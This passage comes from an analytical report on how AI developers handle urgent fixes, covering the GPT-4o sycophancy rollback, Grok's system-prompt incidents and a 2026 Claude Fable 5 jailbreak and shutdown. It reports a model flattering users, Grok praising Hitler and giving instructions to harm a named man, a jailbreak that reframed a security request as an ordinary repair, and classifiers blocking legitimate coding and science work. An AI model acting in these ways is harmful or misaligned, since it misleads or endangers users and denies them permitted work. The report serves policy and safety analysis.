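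After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the update it rolled back in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

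The commitment to let testers' doubts block a release directly addresses what went wrong in April. But OpenAI's list covers planned launches and has no rule for prompt edits like the one on Sunday night. OpenAI also did not report what tests it ran on the new prompt or how much the edit reduced the flattery.

### When an old version is safe to restore

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o with less checking than a new fix would have needed, mainly because so many people had already used it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A fault that affects one in a million of them would reach about 500 people a week, so users have a good chance of running into faults that a few hours of testing would miss. Nobody would have used a newly retrained model yet, and the fine-tuning experiments show that retraining might have introduced faults on unrelated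 subjects.

The inequality for patching early shows how much this evidence matters. In the invented example, a 20% chance of a harmful regression put the break-even point at about 16 days. If restoring an old version stops the same harm with only a 2% chance of a harmful regression, the break-even point moves to about 160 days. The developer still has to review the change retrospectively, but has far more time to do it.

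This holds only if restoring the old version stops the harm. The developer has to check that before relying on a rollback, and the old test results may not help. The earlier GPT-4o had passed a release process with no specific test for sycophancy, so its approval was little evidence that it didn't flatter users.

There was some reason to suspect that the restored version of ChatGPT was also sycophantic. Altman had blamed the last couple of updates, but OpenAI withdrew only the latest. TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* mentions people who said that ChatGPT had supported a loved one's religious delusions, in some cases before the withdrawn update, though their accounts don't show how common the problem was or what caused it. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which is compatible with some remaining flattery. Results from running the new sycophancy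 tests on both versions would have been much clearer evidence, but neither of OpenAI's two posts about the episode includes them.

A rollback can also undo an earlier fix. Suppose a developer retrains its model on Monday to stop a jailbreak, releases a personality update on Thursday, and finds on Sunday that the update has made the model rude. If it restores the version from before Monday, the rudeness goes away but the jailbreak works again. The developer could avoid this by recording which fixes each checkpoint contains and rerunning the tests for any fix the old version might lack. Because these tests are targeted, the rollback would still take much less work than a new model.

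### The edit at 3:15 a.m.

People on X, the social network that xAI owns, can ask Grok a question by tagging its account in a post, and it replies in public. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for these replies without authorisation, according to a statement from xAI that VentureBeat reproduces.

Grok then began bringing up South Africa in response to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and went on to discuss attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show and got an answer about "white genocide", a claim about South Africa that Musk has often promoted. She told Newsday (2025) that the answers kept making nearly identical points,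 which suggested that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions.

xAI said only that the edit directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". When users asked Grok itself, it described an instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view even in answers to unrelated questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*. Chatbots often invent such details, so the exact wording is unreliable, but an instruction like that would explain what Grok did.

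The company never gave a time for the reversal. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. 404 Media says it lasted all afternoon, and Newsday says the fixes came the same Wednesday. Even if 404 Media meant afternoon on the US East Coast, the edit was probably live for more than six hours. If the fixes came that day, it was live for no more than 21 hours.

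xAI restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). But on Thursday 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and suggested that someone might have manipulated the numbers for political reasons. DeepLearning.AI reports that xAI blamed the unauthorised edit for this too. If so, the edit was still affecting some answers the day after the apparent fix.

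The older prompt may also have contributed to Grok's doubts about established history. The Register's *Whodunit?* (2025) noted that the instructions xAI published that week told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". Restoring them might have stopped the talk about South Africa but not these doubts. By 21 May, The Decoder found that Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

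### What xAI promised and left out

xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit. It said that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes, and it made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

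VentureBeat pointed out that xAI's statement did not name the person responsible, quote the text of the edit or explain how it got past the review. xAI also did not disclose what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The most serious omission is how the edit got past the review, because without that explanation nobody outside xAI could judge whether the new checks would prevent a repeat.

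In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should" because users could see the prompts. Making the prompts visible helped people find the fault, but only after the instruction was affecting answers, and it didn't stop another unauthorised edit in May.

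The May edit is relevant to emergency changes because a system prompt is one of the quickest tools for an urgent fix, and one xAI employee could change it on the live service without review, before most of the company was awake. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that retraining Grok to bring up the subject more subtly would have taken much longer. The edit was not itself an emergency change. It was unauthorised, xAI had not declared an emergency, and nobody has suggested that the person who made it was trying to prevent urgent harm.

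A software check like Google's, which requires the same review for settings as for code, could have blocked the edited prompt. If the employee had bypassed the check with a break-glass override, the security team would have received an alert at 3:15 a.m., and xAI might have reversed the edit before most Americans got up.

### Old instructions return in July

Grok failed in public again less than two months later. On 6 July 2025, xAI uploaded a new prompt to GitHub that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, according to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that another new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. xAI made these changes deliberately, and anyone could read them on GitHub.

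At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software that feeds instructions to the Grok account on X. xAI said the update accidentally added old instructions that the company no longer used. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without users steering it towards Nazi subjects (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)). It also posted instructions for harming a named man. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

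xAI's full explanation appears on a web page called *groks instructies*. Staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. They later identified the lines responsible through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". When the conversation contained extremist posts, Grok therefore tended to continue in the same spirit instead of refusing.

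xAI switched off the account at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. Staff had noticed the problem that morning, at least three hours before the shutdown. The company's other Grok services didn't depend on this account and kept running, so switching it off earlier would have caused users little disruption. Staff did not need to know which sentence was responsible to stop the posts.

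xAI also announced that day that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" and was removing the offensive posts (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). It then deleted the old instructions and tested the whole system again, including on simulations of the conversations that had produced the bad answers. Those simulations were a sensible choice, because Grok's behaviour depended heavily on what other people had written. A test with isolated, polite questions could have missed the fault.

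xAI's explanation leaves some doubt about the cause. On the night of 8 July, the company also removed the "politically incorrect" line it had published two days earlier, according to GitHub records cited by WSJ. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* makes clear that this line was separate from the old instructions. In its statement, xAI blamed only the old instructions and did not mention the newer line. Its ablation experiments may have ruled that line out, but the company published no results from them. The two sets of instructions may also have been worse together than separately, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its April update.

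The July update was in effect an accidental partial rollback, because it restored old instructions without the rest of the system they had been used with. xAI has not explained how Grok behaved when it last used those instructions, but even if Grok had behaved well, that would not have shown they were safe alongside a newer prompt.

### Did xAI keep its May promises?

xAI had kept part of its promise to publish prompts. Outsiders could read the 6 July changes on GitHub, and reporters wrote about them within days. But the line about offending people who were politically correct was missing from the published history, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, discovered. xAI may have retired that line before it started publishing prompts in May, so its absence doesn't prove that the company hid it. Still, for 16 hours Grok followed instructions that the public record did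 not contain.

Willison recommended updating the public record automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate". That would help only if the system recorded the final text that reached the model. In July other software added instructions to the prompt, so a copy of the prompt file alone could have missed them.

Published prompts also can't explain everything a chatbot does. The Decoder reported that after xAI removed the February instruction about Musk and Trump, Grok's answers on the subject stayed milder than before, even though the company said the prompt had not changed. Retraining or some other control could have caused this, but someone reading the prompt couldn't tell.

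It is harder to judge xAI's promise that employees could no longer change the prompt without review, because the company says nobody set out to edit the prompt in July. xAI described extensive tests for new models, including running the system prompt in simulated conversations, but did not say whether it ran any of them on this software update. It could have reviewed every deliberate prompt edit and still missed this change, much as Cloudflare controlled its main change carefully and then caused an outage by switching off a testing tool.

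xAI did worst on its promise of monitoring. It had said that a team would watch Grok's answers at all hours so that it could respond faster. In its July statement, xAI mentioned monitoring by technical staff and help from users, but no round-the-clock team. The bad update went live at 11 p.m., and xAI says it discovered the problem the next morning. There may have been few offensive posts overnight, but a team set up to respond quickly should not have taken until mid-afternoon to switch off an account that was praising Hitler.

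Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025 xAI was regularly publishing the system prompts for several Grok products. Anthropic published prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, but the institute did not find that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had done so for their most advanced systems. xAI's record in 2025 nevertheless shows that publishing prompts is a poor substitute for checking them before deployment.

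### Prompts that collect quick fixes

Other developers also use system prompts for rapid repairs. Platformer describes the writer Drew Breunig's review of Claude's 17,000-word system prompt. Breunig found many "hotfixes", short passages that Anthropic had apparently added to correct problems after the model's release. One told Claude that Trump was president, because its training data ended in October 2024. A line like that is probably harmless, but many small repairs can make a prompt very different from the version the developer originally tested, even if each one looked too minor for a full re-evaluation.

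xAI itself returned to this method a week after the antisemitic posts. Its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when a user asked what it thought. On 15 July the company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and published the change on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded. This was a quick fix for a specific fault, and outsiders could see exactly what xAI had done.

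Prompt edits get weak review partly because they look like ordinary writing and are easy to undo, but they can still change a model's behaviour substantially while they are live. Between February and July 2025, xAI's prompts for Grok included an instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump, an unauthorised edit about South Africa, and old lines restored by mistake. Each changed Grok's public answers before users or staff caught it.

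Prompt edits would still be useful in an emergency if they required a second person's approval and an hour of automated tests before going live. In the invented example, a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day, so an hour's delay would allow about 0.4 units of harm, compared with the 130 that patching early prevents. The company would need someone available to approve the edit at 3 a.m., which a round-the-clock team could provide.

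## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a jailbreak, a shutdown and a new classifier

OpenAI and xAI chose how to repair their chatbots in 2025, but in June 2026 the US government forced a decision on Anthropic. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, officials demanded that it deal with a newly reported jailbreak. That evening they issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier that blocked the reported technique but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

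### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strictest safeguards the company had ever used, because Anthropic believes that only the most skilled human experts can match the underlying model at finding and exploiting such flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

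Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

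Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The 90-minute deadline comes only from Anthropic's side. Fortune (2026) also attributes it to a source familiar with the company, who may be the same person.

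Even if a fix was an option, 90 minutes was too short for one. Anthropic can take days to deploy a new classifier after training and evaluating it, so only restricting access could have met the deadline.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. President Trump had approved the government's decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity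 weaknesses*.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline.

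### How serious was the bypass?

Officials took the report seriously partly because it came from a source that the administration, as CNAS notes, described as a "highly credible trusted partner". They also worried about Mythos, the model behind Fable. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

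Anthropic called the technique a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic and outside testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

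Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic then said that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

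Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its 12 June statement, so officials had slightly more reason for concern than it suggested. Anthropic says it tries to stop Fable from generating exploits automatically but deliberately allows some searching for flaws.

The tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, since weak and strong models both find easy flaws. To learn whether the technique gave access to Fable's unusual abilities, someone would have to try it on flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

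Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert to have done so. She built Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report flaws, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

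In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as an ordinary repair. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. In her view, this was not a bypass, because people who defend software need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair. She argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

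*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that several other models could do similar work. But apart from Moussouris, the signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter shows the profession's opinion of the order more than it confirms her reading of the evidence.

Both sides could be partly right. The report may have demonstrated only routine work, while the same weakness may have allowed something worse that nobody had tried. In the inequality for patching early, the two sides disagree about h, the harm per day that a fix would prevent. If Anthropic was right, h was close to zero and a faster fix would have prevented almost no harm, whereas if the officials were right, h was large enough that each day of delay mattered.

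### The new classifier

Anthropic considered the technique harmless but trained a new classifier to block it. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it had already made this "safety margin" larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The Amazon technique elicited behaviour that Anthropic places inside the margin, so blocking it meant stricter enforcement of a rule that already covered a lot of legitimate work.

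The new classifier interrupts some work that should be allowed under Anthropic's own policy. In July the company published a list of what Fable's cyber classifiers should and should not block. The harmless uses they should not block include debugging and repairing simple or already known flaws. The new classifier interrupts some of this work to stop a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers no special help.

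Anthropic's admission about coding supports Moussouris's warning about the side effects of blocking the technique, though she was wrong if she meant that the company couldn't block it. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that defenders now get a weaker model for everyday work. Neither she nor Anthropic gives measurements.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". An outside test of a fix before it goes live is valuable, and neither OpenAI nor xAI mentioned one in 2025. But the praise also covers the old safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on them. It also fits poorly with the officials' view that the old safeguards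 were too weak for the model to stay online.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, a claim Anthropic did not make. CAISI's own results would show whether it did, but shortly before Fable's release, officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

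### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic's account of the fix omits several figures that a reader would need to judge it, most importantly the false positive rate before and after the change. As an invented example, if users send 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the old classifier blocked 1% of them, a new rate of 1.5% would block another 50,000 a day, and a rate of 5% would block another 400,000. Either increase would fit the statement that the new classifier flags harmless requests "more often".

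Anthropic also gives no sample size for the 99% figure. If it made 100 attempts, a single success would lower the block rate from 100% to 99%. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester would need to see about 300 attempts in a row fail. The company also does not say how the classifier handles altered versions of the technique, which matters because even the best defence in RapidResponseBench stopped fewer altered attacks than attacks of the original kind.

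Anthropic didn't list the tests it ran on the new classifier before release, or say whether it repeated the tests from Fable's launch or first tried the classifier on a small share of traffic. It had disclosed much more in June. According to SC Media, outsiders had made 2,000 submissions to a private bug bounty without finding a jailbreak, and one partner had tried 30 publicly known techniques on the final version. Another partner, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, had exploited a Firefox flaw after five days of work. Those results are for the safeguards used before the new classifier.

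Nobody outside the talks knows when the classifier was ready. If Anthropic took 17 days to finish it, the shutdown lasted about as long as the work required, but if it took three, most of the shutdown was spent on negotiation. Because the model was offline, Anthropic had time to test the classifier as a normal change instead of an emergency one, though its account doesn't show whether it did.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

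The dispute lasted partly because the two sides had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

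An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond tools already available, and breadth is how many attacks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

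*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4. An example of a common database attack, taken from ordinary tutorials, is CJS-0. The same behaviour can move between levels over time. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, before it became public in December 2021 would have rated high. Today it would rate zero because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

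The assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, the lack of a quick remedy, and a combination with other known weaknesses. The assessor needs this flexibility because adding scores can hide an extreme one. Suppose every criterion runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A secret technique that helps experts do something devastating, but only against one type of flaw and with great effort, might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Many people would worry more about it than about a well-known trick that helps attackers only slightly but works easily everywhere, which would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13.

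The ban on lowering a level applies only after a company has added up the scores, so the company can still choose low scores in the first place. The score for capability gain matters most, since a zero there ends the assessment, and it is also the score on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. Anthropic's test results would presumably put the Amazon technique at CJS-0, but an official who believed that it exposed Mythos's abilities would give it a much higher level. The scale has no procedure for settling that disagreement.

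Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but warn that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks in their own models. They propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to count the case in published statistics. This would be a sensible addition, because a firm has an even stronger motive to choose a low score when its model could be shut down.

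*Resilient Cyber* compares the jailbreak severity scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The system's basic score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does, and under a US government directive, federal agencies' repair deadlines no longer depend on it. A jailbreak severity score could mislead in the same way, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can operate a company's servers.

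### What the scale commits Anthropic to do

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how strongly to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

This is the closest thing in Anthropic's announcement to a rule for emergency changes, but it covers only how such a change begins. The company sets no time limit for confirming the severity, which the two sides could not agree on in June. It also doesn't say which tests a preliminary mitigation may skip, who approves it or when a retrospective review must follow. Its example of the worst class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer should be able to act before that point, and ServiceNow's definition of an emergency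 would allow this because it includes imminent harm.

Anthropic also makes no comparable promise for jailbreaks at the lower levels. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to such findings but decide alone when to fix problems and don't guarantee that they will act.

Four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS had proposed its own. The two lists overlap considerably.

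| Question | Criterion in the draft scale | Criterion in the CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work for? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within and across subjects |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
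| Does it work in long conversations and tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a model that works by itself for hours can do more damage than one that answers a single question. In its account of Fable's release, CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. The draft scale is more precise than the CNAS account, which gives no scores or levels.

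The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the assessment, through a permanent process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries it on models from across the industry and judges its severity. The government would then match its response to the risk, from asking for a patch to restricting access to verified users or cutting off the public. In June, such a process could have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models before officials issued the order. Officials would still have needed a way to act during the first few hours, before anyone had finished testing.

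Neither proposal seems to have become a working standard. In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft, and no developer appears to have published a rating of a newly reported jailbreak. But Anthropic has opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

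### Withdrawing a model while a fix is tested

Unlike an early patch, withdrawing the model stops the harm without adding an untested change, but users lose the service. The earlier invented example, in which a jailbreak does 10 units of harm a day and full tests take 14 days, can show when withdrawal is better. If the developer patches after one day and would need three days to reverse a harmful regression, the total expected harm is 34 units: 10 while it tests and 24 from a possible regression. If it withdraws the model at once and waits for the full tests, it avoids both but loses 14 days of service. Withdrawal is then better only if each lost day does less than about 2.4 units of harm (34 ÷ 14).

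If a regression would take 30 days to reverse, the expected harm of patching early rises to 250 units, and withdrawal is better as long as each day without service does less than about 18 units of harm. The developer can also combine the two by withdrawing the model for one day of minimal testing and then releasing the patch. This is better than leaving the model online during the tests if a day without service does less harm than a day of the jailbreak.

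Each day without Fable was probably a serious loss. Anthropic described it as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although users could still use all of Anthropic's older models. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access to it. A weakness in Fable's safeguards was a poor reason to end their access to Mythos, since Anthropic had already trusted them with a version that had fewer safeguards.

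The order was also poorly targeted for stopping a jailbreak, because it distinguished people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using the technique while a French hospital lost access. Herrera and Nolan quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, who thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never designed for publicly available AI services.

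A narrower restriction might have worked. Fable's system could already send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have redirected all requests involving software security, or even all programming, while it tested the new classifier. Programmers would have lost a great deal, but everyone else could have kept using the model. Nothing in the published accounts shows whether either side considered this. It might not have satisfied officials, who reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass.

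Anthropic had to wait for the government to agree before it could restore Fable 5, whereas a developer that withdraws its own model can restore it when the tests are finished. The government had published no conditions for agreeing, and without them a developer can't tell which test results would end the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

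### What outside pressure achieved

Government pressure produced a fix that Anthropic might otherwise have made slowly or not at all, and it also seems to have improved the company's procedures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic's programme for reporting biological and chemical jailbreaks still binds researchers to secrecy, while its programme for cyber jailbreaks, created after the shutdown, is open. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the biological risks are no less severe. Anthropic also promised to share new safeguards with the government so that officials could test them independently.

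But a company under this pressure has a strong incentive to block too much. Officials can punish it for a jailbreak that gets through, while blocking harmless requests causes no comparable trouble with the government. Moussouris expects other US developers to tighten their safeguards too, so that they aren't singled out. That prediction is reasonable but hard to verify from outside. Anthropic was not the only company affected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

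It is also unclear how much of the pressure was about the jailbreak. The administration and Anthropic had already fought over military uses of Anthropic's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to Mythos. Fortune summarises another report that mentioned a suspicion about Chinese access, but Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. If such concerns drove the shutdown, a faster patch might not have prevented it.

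Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. That would be a better way to put pressure on a developer than a phone call with a short deadline. But an emergency process has to work even when the facts are incomplete, and a developer that waits for proof of harm before restricting anything will sometimes wait too long.

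### A broad safeguard made narrower in August

Anthropic handled biology differently from the start. Fable can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could substantially help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic therefore launched Fable with a block on almost all biology questions, which went to a weaker model instead. It knew that this would frustrate students, doctors and researchers, but waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everybody by weeks or months.

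*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, in independent tests, Fable's score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. The questions cover more than biology, but the drop indicates how much legitimate scientific work the safeguards could block.

On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one. Staff had rewritten its rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and sensitive research. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to the weaker model.

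When a mistake could be catastrophic, a developer adding an urgent safeguard does well to block a broad subject first, which is quick and needs little precision, and then narrow the block as a normal change with time for testing. This works only if the developer does narrow it later. The narrower classifier made Fable more convenient, blocking 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the classifier misses, so it is unclear whether Fable stayed as safe.

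The coding classifier from June needs the same attention. Anthropic promised to refine it and reduce false positives, but did not say when. The August update covered only biology, and the company gave no comparable figure for programmers.

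## What current rules require when a deployed model is changed

Anthropic and the US government negotiated Fable 5's return without a published procedure for testing the fix, but several published rules cover changes to deployed models. As of early December 2026, the European Union's code of practice may require a full risk assessment before a patch goes live. California requires a public report only if the patch "substantially" modifies the model, and the developer can publish that report at the same time as the patch. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of these rules sets a deadline for reviewing an emergency fix that is already in service.

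### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security rules (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) are for the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

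A company that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model, explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. These are risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined", which can happen after a serious incident or a near miss, or when the model gets further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.

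The company normally has to complete the update within a "reasonable" time. But if its own deliberate change triggers the update, it must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. The deadline is therefore flexible when someone discovers a new jailbreak, but the company can't release a risky repair until both steps are done.

That wait could be long, because the company has to identify the systemic risks, test the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and assess the model again. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and the company normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators. It can reuse earlier results that still apply, so a company that changed only a classifier would probably not have to measure the model's underlying abilities again. CSET, a research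 centre at Georgetown University, likewise reads the Code as requiring the risk process before a "significant update".

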